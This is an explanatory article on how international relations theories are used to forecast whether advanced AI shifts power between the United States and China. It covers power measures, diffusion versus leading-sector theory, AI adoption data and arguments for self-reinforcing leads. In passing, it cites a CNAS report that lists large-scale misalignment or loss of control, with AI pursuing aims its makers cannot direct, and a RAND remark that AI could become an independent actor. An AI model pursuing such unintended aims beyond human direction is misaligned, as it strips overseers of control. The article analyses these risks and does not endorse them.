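# How theories of international relations are used to forecast great-power shifts from advanced AI

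## What a forecast of a power shift has to predict

International relations theory is the branch of political science that explains how states deal with one another, including why they arm, form alliances, trade, threaten and fight. Scholars based most of it on world politics since the early nineteenth century, especially the two world wars and the Cold War. In the 2020s, analysts at universities, think tanks and AI companies began using these theories to forecast how advanced AI will change the balance of power between the strongest states, above all the United States and China. Some forecast that one country will pull far ahead of all others, some that a rival will start a war because it would rather fight now than submit later, and some that surprisingly little will change.

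These forecasts all concern a power shift, which is a change in one state's economic or military strength relative to another's. The claim that "whoever builds the most advanced AI first will dominate the world" combines several predictions about engineering, economics, armies and government decisions, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

### Great powers and the two meanings of power

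Scholars disagree about how strong a state has to be to count as a great power. For John Mearsheimer, it must be able to put up a serious fight against the strongest state in an all-out conventional war. For Nuno Monteiro, it must be able to sustain operations in a distant region without help, at a level close to the leader's. Jennifer Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) reviews these definitions, then compares the states that historians broadly agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 with the leading state of their day, decade by decade, rather than adopting any of the definitions. Most were much weaker than the leader. The median great power had 27% of the leading state's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), and the middle half of the cases ranged from 17% to 45%. The Soviet Union sustained decades of costly rivalry with the United States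 even though its GDP peaked at about 44% of the American level.

This finding means that a state can fall far behind and remain a serious opponent, so AI may not settle the contest between the United States and China. Lind counts these two as today's only great powers and so calls the present system bipolar. A unipolar system has one great power, and a multipolar system has three or more.

In this literature, states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can enforce treaties or protect the weak. Each government therefore has to watch how its strength compares with that of others, which is why the theories focus on relative power. If AI doubled the output of both the United States and China, both would be richer, but neither would have gained on the other.

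"Power" also has two meanings that forecasts tend to confuse. It can mean a state's resources, such as money, people, factories and weapons, or its control over outcomes, meaning its ability to get other states to do what they otherwise would not. A state's resources often don't match its control over outcomes. The United States had far more of every resource than North Vietnam and still did not get the outcome it fought for. Japan before the Second World War had a low GDP per head for a great power, as Lind points out, yet it mobilized an enormous military. Because resources are easier to count, most forecasts predict resources and then draw conclusions about outcomes. That inference may be sound, but it needs its own support.

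### The technology in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across almost all cognitive tasks. The difference matters because a state with an unlimited supply of competent analysts and engineers is in a different position from a state with AI that can reason better than any government. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI laboratories expect current methods to keep producing progress, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. He adds that other researchers doubt this and that superintelligence is not guaranteed.

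Neither term has a precise threshold. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' work on AGI and global risk broadly agreed that the concept of AGI is open to dispute, and that the dangers grow as systems get better at reasoning and acting on their own, rather than at a single milestone (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). If a forecast begins "once a state has AGI", it may therefore be hard to tell whether even that condition has been met.

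Many analysts prefer to treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and becomes useful in most industries, as electricity did. OpenAI argues in a paper on international security that such advances, together with long-run shifts in economic strength, have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock built for commercial navigation. It let ships determine their longitude, which allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them.

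### From a capable machine to a changed world

A forecast that runs all the way from AI research to world politics has to cover five steps. Different theories speak to different ones.

1. AI gains capability. International relations theory is silent here and takes its input from AI forecasters.
2. A state turns the capability into output and military strength. Theories of new industries and of technology's spread through an economy address output, and adoption-capacity theory, about the money and organizational flexibility that militaries need, addresses armies.
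3. The state gains more than its rivals do. Theories of diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to others, bear on this, as do arguments about leads that feed on themselves.
4. Rivals respond. Balancing theory predicts that they arm and seek allies, while deterrence theory asks what nuclear weapons still let them refuse.
5. War, coercion or settlement follows. Power transition theory and the theory of preventive war compete to say which.

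If a forecast depends on five steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. People who find each step plausible can easily overestimate this combined chance.

The steps also do not have to happen in order. Rivals can respond to a capability before it exists if they expect it. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends this kind of early response. It proposes that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

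The same report is the most direct recent treatment of the link between having AGI and having power. It assumes a world in which AGI exists or is about to, without judging whether it will arrive, and examines what would follow for the United States and China. Its central claim is that success in building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would still have to apply the system to particular tasks that are worth doing, and the system would have to do them at a lower cost than the alternatives. CNAS allows that the conversion might sometimes fail. For example, a country would gain little from a brilliant missile design if its factories could not build the missile, or from an artificial analyst that cost more to run than a human one.

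CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend or that their makers can no longer direct
- downstream political effects

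The growth, information and military mechanisms could all strengthen the state that builds AGI, whereas losing control of the system could weaken that state, and might do so before any rival acts. Political effects could go either way. The report recommends, among other things, programs to cushion AGI's impact on society, so that the country that wins the race does not fall into disorder at home. A forecast that considers only the military mechanism, as many do, omits most of the ways it could turn out wrong.

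CNAS offers a framework that it describes as based on "informed speculation". It assigns no weights to the mechanisms and says little about the third step in the list above, whether the leader's gain would outlast a rival's attempt to catch up. RAND, an American research organization, examines that question in a separate model. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing.

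### Three ways to measure power

A forecaster needs a measure of power to say that one state has gained more than another. According to a codebook from the University of Denver's Korbel School, GDP and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) are the two most popular measures in quantitative research.

One advantage of GDP is that statistical offices publish it regularly for almost every country. Analysts can compare it at market exchange rates or adjust it for price differences using purchasing power parity. The choice makes a large difference for a country like China, where many things are cheap. The usual criticism of GDP is that it overrates states with large, poor populations. Many subsistence farmers together can produce a large GDP, but they eat nearly everything they grow, which leaves little to pay for a navy.

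CINC comes from the Correlates of War project, which gathers data on conflict between states. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and combines six indicators into the index: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state's CINC score for a given year is the simple average of its shares of the world total for each indicator. In principle the score runs from 0 to 1. The highest on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to the documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software tool for loading the data.

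Because each indicator counts for a sixth of the score, an error in one can distort the total substantially. Correlates of War once found a typing error that had made Russia's armed forces in 2000 about fifteen times too large. Correcting it cut Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05. A more serious problem is that the index counts steel and people but not skill, organization or technology. As a result, Lind notes, CINC shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, when the Soviets were falling behind technologically, and ranks India third in the world in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain.

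Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that both measures are flawed because they include a country's assets but not its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but the state also has to feed, police and care for it, and only the resources left over can be used to compete abroad. Because those resources are hard to estimate directly, Beckley approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per head, which accounts for both size and efficiency. The product equals GDP squared divided by population.

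An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. State A has an output of $18 trillion and 1.4 billion people, or about $12,900 per head. State B has an output of $30 trillion and 340 million people, or about $88,200 per head. A has 60% of B's power by GDP but only about 9% by Beckley's measure. Now suppose that AI doubles output in one or both states while their populations stay the same.

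| A's power as a share of B's | By GDP | By Beckley's measure |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 9% |
| Output doubles in A only | 120% | 35% |
| Output doubles in B only | 30% | 2% |
| Output doubles in both | 60% | 9% |

Because Beckley's measure squares output, doubling one state's output changes the ratio between two states' scores fourfold. This affects how large an AI boom has to be before it counts as a power shift. Lind calculated the historical range for Beckley's measure too, and the middle half of past great powers had between 8% and 28% of the leader's score. State A is just above the bottom of that range. If A's output stayed the same and B's grew by 5%, A would fall below it. B's output would have to grow to three and a half times its present size to push A below the corresponding range for GDP. (Lind's data are adjusted for prices and the invented figures are not, so the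 comparison is loose.) Two analysts who agreed about what AI will do to both economies could therefore still disagree about whether A remained a great power, if they used different measures.

The measures would be even less reliable if AI replaced labor altogether. GDP would hold up best because it counts output whether a person or a machine produces it, although it would understate the change if competition drove the price of machine work toward zero. CINC would do badly because two of its six indicators count inhabitants, and those would not change. A third counts soldiers, so a state that replaced troops with more effective drones, cutting its share of the world's soldiers from 12% to 6%, would lose one percentage point of measured power. Data centers would count only through the electricity they consume.

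Beckley's measure has a different problem, because GDP per head indicates skill and organization only as long as people do the producing. Suppose a third state, C, has 10 million inhabitants and a $3 trillion economy that consists largely of automated data centers. C has a sixth of A's output, but Beckley's formula gives it 34% of B's power, nearly four times A's score. That may be right if C's machines can also build and operate weapons and A's population is only a burden. It could equally be an artifact of dividing by population when population no longer matters. None of these measures was designed for an economy in which the amount of work done depends little on the number of workers. The section on past forecasts discusses whether any of them predicts who wins disputes.

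### Four kinds of statement about the future

Writers on AI and world politics make several kinds of claim in much the same tone of voice, and the claims need different evidence.

An explanation accounts for something that has already happened, as when Lind writes that the shift to bipolarity explains the worsening of relations between the United States and China. Several explanations can fit the same outcome, and one that fits the past well may not fit the next case.

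A conditional prediction has the form "if this, then that". For example, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's policy institute, argues that political and military realities would limit what even a very smart and very fast machine could achieve. It concludes that, to the extent policymakers agree, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely. If policymakers do not agree and a war breaks out, the prediction has not failed, because its condition was never met. A conditional prediction also gives no reason to expect its outcome unless there is reason to think the condition will be met. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* makes this point against forecasts of runaway dominance, which depend on a breakthrough that its owner can defend from imitators. It argues that nobody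 has established that there will be one.

A scenario describes a possible future without giving its probability. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sketches four scenarios that differ in who controls AI: American companies, the American government, Chinese organizations after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and firms. A later RAND study compares a world of specialized AI tools with a world of autonomous AI agents. It uses a model to simulate growth from 2025 to 2045 many times, and suggests that embracing agents could let an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. But it warns that the scenarios "are not meant to be interpreted as predictions".

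The warning matters because such a figure is easily mistaken for a forecast. In the invented example, if only B had the extra growth for twenty years, A would go from 60% of B's output to just under 30%. Despite this huge relative decline, A would still be slightly above the median great power of the past two centuries. By Beckley's measure, however, A would be down to about 2% of B's level.

Scenarios can be used to argue for a policy as well as to analyze one. Anthropic, an American AI developer, contrasts a future in which democracies set the rules for AI with another in which the United States leaves loopholes in its controls on computing power and Chinese firms catch up or overtake. Anthropic competes with those firms, so it has a commercial interest in the tighter controls it is arguing for. This interest doesn't make the scenarios wrong, but it is a reason to ask how the company chose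 these two from the many possible futures.

A probability forecast names an event, a date, a way of measuring the event and a probability. An example is "There is a 15% chance that in 2035 the GDP of the United States, at market exchange rates, will be more than three times China's." Only forecasts of this kind can be scored, by collecting a hundred that each give a 15% chance and checking whether about fifteen of the events happened. CNAS declines to say whether or when AGI will emerge, so its framework can't produce such a probability without a separate estimate from someone else.

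### What nearly every forecast takes for granted

A structural assumption is a premise about how the world is arranged that a forecast relies on but does not prove. Nearly all the theories make the same four, and AI makes each somewhat less reliable.

Most theories treat the state as a single decision-maker that commands the resources on its territory. Segal observes that the ability to build advanced models, and the understanding of what they can do, lies mainly with private laboratories, which increasingly rival states in power and reach. Whether the best American model counts as American power therefore depends on the relationship between the government and the company that built it. The scenarios of Pavel and colleagues differ in how they describe this relationship.

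The theories also assume that governments, as well as scholars, can measure power, since leaders can't fear a rival's rise unless they can see it. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, considers AI harder to monitor in many respects than a nuclear program, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), because chips, data centers, energy and skilled staff all have civilian uses and so aren't evidence of a secret project. CNAS divides the future into four phases (both states pursuing AGI, one close to achieving it, one possessing it, both possessing it) and concedes that these might blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. Two governments could then act on opposite beliefs about which was ahead.

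The assumption that power shifts gradually is partly built into the data. Lind's ratios are ten years apart, which is reasonable for the rise of Germany or the decline of Britain. A lead that opened in 2027 and closed in 2029 would not appear in such a series, though it might last long enough for a war. Theories fitted to slow shifts may still hold for fast ones, but their past success is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

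Finally, the theories assume that human leaders make the decisions. These leaders fear death and defeat, misjudge each other, and answer to generals or voters. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AI could become "an actor, not just a factor" in geopolitics, with motives that differ from those of any government or company. Even without such a radical change, the assumption weakens if governments let machines do more of the work of judging threats and choosing responses. There is no historical record of how such machines behave in a crisis between great powers.

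## Economic power from new industries or from wide adoption

A state can lead the world in AI research and still gain little economic strength if the research does not raise output. Scholars disagree about where output must rise. According to leading-sector theory, a state rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting its monopoly profits. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a state rises by getting a general-purpose technology into use throughout its economy, whether or not its own firms invented it. A forecaster who accepts leading-sector theory would therefore track AI laboratories and chip designers, while one who accepts Ding's argument would track the use of AI in places such as insurers, hospitals and machine shops.

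### The leading-sector account

The theory grew out of the "product cycle", a pattern in trade that the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1966. Firms tend to launch a new product in a rich country, where customers can afford it and engineers can work near them while adjusting the design. For some years these firms have few competitors and can charge monopoly prices at home and abroad. As the design settles, production becomes routine and cheap labor starts to matter more than skilled engineers. Factories then move abroad, and the country that invented the product may end up importing it.

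Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, applied this account of firms to states. Profits from new industries pay for the leading state's investment, its navy and its commitments overseas, but only until the know-how spreads and other countries can copy the industry. Rivals then earn the income while the leader still has the commitments, and the leader declines unless it develops another new industry.

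George Modelski and William Thompson's *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996) argues that innovations arrive in waves of roughly fifty to sixty years, that each wave is concentrated in one country, and that a period of world leadership rests on two successive waves with a major war between them. On this account, Britain's modern leadership rested first on cotton and iron and then on railways, and America's first on steel, chemicals and electric power and then on cars, aircraft and electronics. Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, summarized the historical claim as hegemony through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

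### Ding's account

Ding set out his alternative in a doctoral thesis and then in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers* (2021), Ding notes that general-purpose technologies also become more useful when combined with complementary inventions, which helps to explain why they take so long to pay off. A factory owner who buys an electric motor gains little until someone has redesigned the machines and the building around it, and every industry has to do that work separately.

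Wide adoption also requires many competent engineers. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure". These institutions need to spread ordinary engineering knowledge of a technology widely enough that a brewery or a railway can hire someone who has it, but they don't have to train the world's best scientists.

In leading-sector theory, the leading country loses its advantage as its technology spreads to other countries, whereas in Ding's theory a country gains its advantage as technology spreads within it.

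| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the main gains come | Early, while the industry is new | Late, often decades after the breakthrough |
| How a state pulls ahead | By inventing first and keeping a monopoly | By adopting more widely than its rivals |
| Source of growth | A few new industries | Higher productivity in most industries |
| Institutions that matter most | Elite research, research spending, protection of secrets | Broad engineering education, links between universities and ordinary firms |

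China's AI industry is a small part of its economy, so wide adoption of AI could add more to growth than the industry itself. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) puts the industry's size at about $180 billion, which is roughly 1% of China's GDP even if all of it counts as value added. If the industry grew by 30% in a year, it would directly add about 0.3 percentage points to national growth. A 0.6% productivity gain across the rest of the economy would add twice as much. A leading sector can still matter out of proportion to its size, because it may supply tax revenue, exports or weapons, but it has to stay dominant for a long time to match even a small general improvement.

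Ding limits his claim to this economic route. In testimony to a US congressional commission, he acknowledged that a focus on innovation may be right for other purposes, such as judging how much prestige a country gets from its science (Ding, 2023). His theory is therefore compatible with a state using a breakthrough for military advantage before its economy has absorbed it.

### The evidence from three industrial revolutions

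Ding tests the two accounts in three historical cases, which are Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, the overtaking of Britain before 1914, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. He uses process tracing, which means following a case step by step to see whether the intermediate events that a theory requires took place. If leading-sector theory is right about Britain, cotton should have driven national productivity early enough to explain Britain's lead. He also considers explanations based on foreign threats and on different types of capitalism. Another chapter uses statistics from a larger group of countries to examine whether software-engineering education is associated with wider use of computers.

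In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argues that Britain's economic rise came from the gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanization through its whole economy, rather than from cotton textiles, its spectacular new industry. In his account, Britain managed this spread better than France or the Netherlands. The institutions that supported it were modest, such as mechanics' institutes that gave evening lectures to working people.

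The years from 1870 to 1914 are the hardest case for leading-sector theory. Germany dominated chemicals, which were among the most advanced industries of the time, and on the eve of the First World War its firms made close to nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States became the leader in productivity. Ding attributes this to machine tools (powered machines for cutting and shaping metal) and the manufacture of interchangeable parts. American firms first used these methods widely to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. These industries faced similar problems in drilling, milling and grinding, so a solution found in one could help the next.

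Electricity shows why the timing matters. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and a little over half by about 1920. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, roughly forty years after the power station opened. The United States did lead in adoption, generating roughly three times as much electricity as Germany by the eve of the First World War, or about twice as much per person. But most of the benefit came too late to explain how America had already overtaken Britain, and machine tools fit the dates much better.

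The result of this case depends a good deal on what counts as overtaking. Ding's thesis describes both the United States and Germany as having overtaken Britain, whereas his later book treats the United States as the country that supplanted it. By 1913, Germany's total output roughly equalled Britain's, but its output per person was still well below Britain's. Germany's chemical industry is evidence for leading-sector theory if Germany counts as a successful challenger, but evidence against it if the test is productivity. Ding now prefers productivity for a principled reason, since large populations can make a state look stronger than it is.

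Japan is the most useful case because the expected shift did not happen. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and several related industries, and leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. But American firms used computers in many more parts of the economy than Japanese firms did, including services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

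David Kang doubts that computers explain why Japan's economy didn't match America's. He argues in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book that includes a reply from Ding, that Japan had too few people and that its governments failed to carry out needed reforms. Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019.

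Ding replies that Japan came close. In the early 1990s, its total GDP reached 71% of America's and its GDP per head peaked at around 85%, whereas China's total GDP is now about 65% of America's. The two Japanese figures must use different prices, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people with 85% of the output per head would produce only about 43% of American GDP. The 71% evidently uses market exchange rates, at which the yen was then very strong, while the 85% adjusts for price differences.

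Ding's conclusion still holds after the correction on the measure he recommends, Beckley's product of GDP and GDP per head. Japan's score is about 36% of America's with the lower figures and about 100% with the higher ones, while China, with four times America's population, scores about 11%. The ranking reverses on total GDP adjusted for prices, because China's economy is already larger than America's by that measure. The reply also does not rule out Kang's other explanation, that a country that stopped reforming might both adopt computers slowly and grow slowly, without the first causing the second.

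### What each theory predicts for AI

Leading-sector theory implies that the country that invents the best AI and prevents others from copying it will win. Analysts who reason this way point to China's rising research spending, patents and scientific papers as signs that it could overtake the United States. The same reasoning supports efforts to stop advanced American technology from reaching China.

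Ding expects the United States to do better, for a different reason. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he argues that China is much better at producing innovations than at spreading them. He finds a precedent in the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite and by 1970 spent a larger share of its income on research than the United States did. American officials worried that it was also producing about twice as many science doctorates. But a 1969 CIA assessment found that the technology in ordinary use in every major Soviet industry lagged behind the West's. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth had slowed, and the country no longer looked like a rising technological power.

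For China, Ding relies on two main indicators. One is a United Nations agency's index of access to information and communications technology, on which China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. The other is the number of universities able to train ordinary AI engineers, which he puts at 159 in the United States and 29 in China for 2020 and 2021. He counted a university if it employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.

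That second indicator fits the theory poorly because a conference paper is evidence of research ability, which Ding says analysts overvalue. A university could teach applied machine learning well without having produced such a paper. The count also predates ChatGPT. Kang further objects that Ding's own book attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, meaning output growth that additional workers, schooling and equipment do not account for. A country with a chronic inability to absorb technology would have struggled to grow that way. However, China may absorb AI less well than it absorbed older technologies.

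AI may also be a poor test of which theory is right. If the United States stays ahead in both building advanced models and using them, an American lead in growth would fit either theory. The theories would be easier to tell apart if the two leads were split, for example if American firms kept the best models and the highest profits while Chinese firms adopted AI more widely.

### How widely the two countries use AI

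The main source on AI use by American businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of employers whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, which more clearly includes a bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements. Poleg, who maintains a chart of the series, shows the two versions separately and warns against reading the jump between them as growth in adoption.

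Estimates from the old series seemed to conflict even before the change. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that employment-weighted adoption had recently fallen by a percentage point, to 11%, with a sharp decline at the largest firms. Both can be true, because adoption can dip at the end of a year of growth, and a count of firms gives small and large firms equal weight.

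Under the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper based on the same survey, gives 18% of firms for the winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The share of firms had reached just over 21% by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis study.

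China publishes no equivalent series, and its official figures are hard to reconcile. In December 2026 Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cited the country's planning agency as saying that AI had penetrated more than 80% of "key industries". At about the same time, Global Times reported an industry ministry official as saying that just over 30% of manufacturers "above the designated size", a category that excludes small firms, had adopted AI. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) cites figures from the market research company IDC that put adoption by industrial enterprises at 9.6% in 2024 and 47.5% in 2025. The newsletter notes that a nearly fivefold increase in one year calls for scrutiny.

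In the 2025 roundtable, the historian Victor Seow asked what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure. The same question applies to the Chinese figures of 80% for industries and 30% for manufacturers, which would be compatible if an industry counted as penetrated when a few of its firms used AI. Officials with adoption targets also have an incentive to choose a generous definition. None of these figures supports the claim that Chinese firms are ahead of American ones. Even the 30% is not comparable, because it covers larger manufacturers, whereas the American series includes small employers in nearly every trade.

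Surveys of larger or more enthusiastic businesses produce much higher numbers in both countries. A KPMG report described in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) found that 81% of the Chinese companies it surveyed had AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69% of its worldwide sample. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese article on the working paper *Firm Data on AI*, reports that 78% of US firms used some form of AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The Census figure for almost the same months was 18%. Comparisons that mix such surveys could rank the two countries in either order, depending on which surveys they use.

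The data on individuals are somewhat better, and they show wider use in the United States. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports an official count of 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, or 42.8% of the population. China Innovation Watch compares this with 54.6% of working-age adults in an American survey from about the same time. Part of the gap arises because the Chinese percentage is of the whole population, including young children and the very old. The Chinese share also rose faster, by 25 percentage points in a year compared with about 10 for the American share.

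Microsoft estimates AI use in both countries with a single method and finds a much wider gap. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that an estimated 31.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 and 16.4% of Chinese used AI in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告* (2026) puts the American figure for the second quarter at 33.0%, 21st in the world. Microsoft relies mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, and acknowledges that its data for China are incomplete.

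The Chinese estimate is almost certainly far too low. It implies about 160 million users, but TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reports 499 million monthly users of dedicated AI apps by May, 382 million of whom used Doubao. These are mostly phone apps, which a company that measures Windows computers would easily miss.

Americans probably still use AI somewhat more overall, but China is catching up quickly in personal use. Use by firms matters most for Ding's theory, and nobody has good data comparing firms in the two countries. His forecast that the United States is better placed to spread AI through its economy is therefore still untested, nearly four years after he made the case to Congress.

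The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they do with the technology. Goldman Sachs surveyed small-business owners who had graduated from its training program. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are not typical of American small-business owners and, if anything, are probably ahead of them in adopting AI.

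### How secure the premises are

Ding chose cases in which a new economic leader emerged or a serious challenger appeared. This is a reasonable way to study how such changes happen, but it can't show how often wide adoption leads to them. That would also require cases of countries that adopted a technology widely without rising in rank. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the world's highest rates of AI use in Microsoft's data, at about 70% and 64% of working-age people, and neither will become a great power as a result. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen argue in the roundtable that wide adoption may be necessary for leadership without being sufficient. The statistical chapter has a larger sample, but it tests whether engineering education promotes the spread of computers, not whether that spread changes the ranking of great powers.

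The cases also depend on which technologies count as general-purpose, and economic historians disagree about that. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar count 24 since the domestication of plants, while many economists discuss only steam, electricity and computers. Both sides of the dispute also cite several of the same technologies. Electric power, for example, is one of Modelski and Thompson's leading sectors and the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Even chemicals are ambiguous, since American firms applied basic chemical processes in many industries while Germany led in the science. A historian who classified chemistry as general-purpose could accept Ding's theory but give a different account of the role of machine tools.

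Drezner thinks the theory is of little use for forecasting, because nobody can identify such technologies in advance. Ding answers that they can be identified, though imperfectly. Sergio Petralia's measure, for example, counts how many technical fields are covered by the patents that mention a technology. Drezner's objection has lost some force for AI, because it is hard to name an industry in which nobody has tried to use it. The uncertainty now is how much AI will raise productivity, which counting patents can't settle.

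Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. He argues that no elected government will act in time if a shift in power begins decades before anyone can see it. Ding concedes that governments may find the policy hard to sustain, partly because its benefits are spread thinly over many industries, while support for a single industry concentrates them on a few grateful recipients. He suggests that governments can at least avoid mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Wei and Solingen point out that governments can also block adoption deliberately, as the Trump administration has tried to do with renewable energy.

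AI might spread much faster than electricity did, which would shorten the delay on which Ding's theory depends. Personal use already has. Three years after ChatGPT's release, more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI, compared with about 20% for personal computers and 30% for the internet at the same stage, according to China Innovation Watch. But trying a chatbot on a phone is much easier than installing a motor in a nineteenth-century factory. A better comparison is how quickly firms reorganize production around AI, which so far looks slow. @IT describes a survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 89% saw no effect of AI on their productivity over the previous three years. Managers expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and 2.3% in the United States.

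American firms do not expect adoption to change suddenly either. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), just over 20% expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026, and the actual share was very close. These expectations cover only six months and are based on the AI that managers already know, so they would probably miss the effect of a much better system.

Faster adoption in both countries would not necessarily favor either one. Ding's mechanism depends on one rival adopting a technology faster than the other. If AI reached nearly every firm in both countries within five years, the country with the better-trained workforce would have little time to build a lead. It would keep an advantage only if it also used the technology better.

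The most serious challenge is that AI might do the engineering itself. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and help to spread itself. Factory owners adopting electricity had to look elsewhere for the knowledge to rewire their buildings, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could study a firm's operations, write the software and train the staff. If it did, America's lead of 159 universities to 29 would matter much less. The next section discusses whether such a system would also speed up its own improvement.

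Current tools have not removed the shortage of skills, at least in small firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), citing the Goldman Sachs survey, reports that a lack of technical expertise still holds back deeper use among rural owners. Most of the AI users in the survey rely on ordinary chatbots, and only 18% use agents. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a separate survey in which 41% of workers cited a skills gap as a barrier and about one in ten had been offered formal training. Only 6% of those who used AI were automating whole workflows with little human involvement. Ding's theory predicts these results, but firms that mostly use free or cheap products are a weak test of what the best systems can do.

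If the 6% figure rose quickly among firms that had hired no engineers, the shortage would be easing. The country with more trained people would then lose much of its advantage to the one with better access to capable AI and enough computing power to run it cheaply. Leading-sector theory would regain some force, because the companies that owned the best systems would sell engineering labor to every other industry, and their government could try to deny it to rival countries.

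## Whether a lead in AI would grow by itself

An AI system that could do engineering for other industries could also do AI research. The first state to have such a system might then improve its AI faster than its rivals could. If so, a small lead would become a large one, and being first would matter more than the theory of slow adoption implies.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). This is a much higher bar than being the strongest state. The United States has been the strongest for decades and still cannot dictate to China or Russia.

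### The argument and its premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI could lift a state over this bar in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he suggests that superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He thinks it could arrive quickly through an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Months could then separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones, so he writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

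The full argument needs five premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so better systems arrive sooner.
2. Better systems raise output across the economy, and not only inside AI laboratories.
3. The extra output pays for more chips, power stations and robots, which produce still more.
4. Rivals can't copy the leader's advances fast enough to keep up.
5. Rivals don't stop the process by force or threats before it is complete.

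The sections on nuclear deterrence and preventive war discuss the last premise, so it is set aside here. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also sets it aside and considers only economic feasibility.

The value of a few months' lead depends on the pace of research. If better methods triple the efficiency of AI training every year, a leader six months ahead of its rival gets about 1.7 times as much (the square root of 3) out of the same computing power. If automation made research four times as fast, a six-month lead would equal two years of progress at the old pace, and the leader would get nine times as much.

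### Why the growth equation matters

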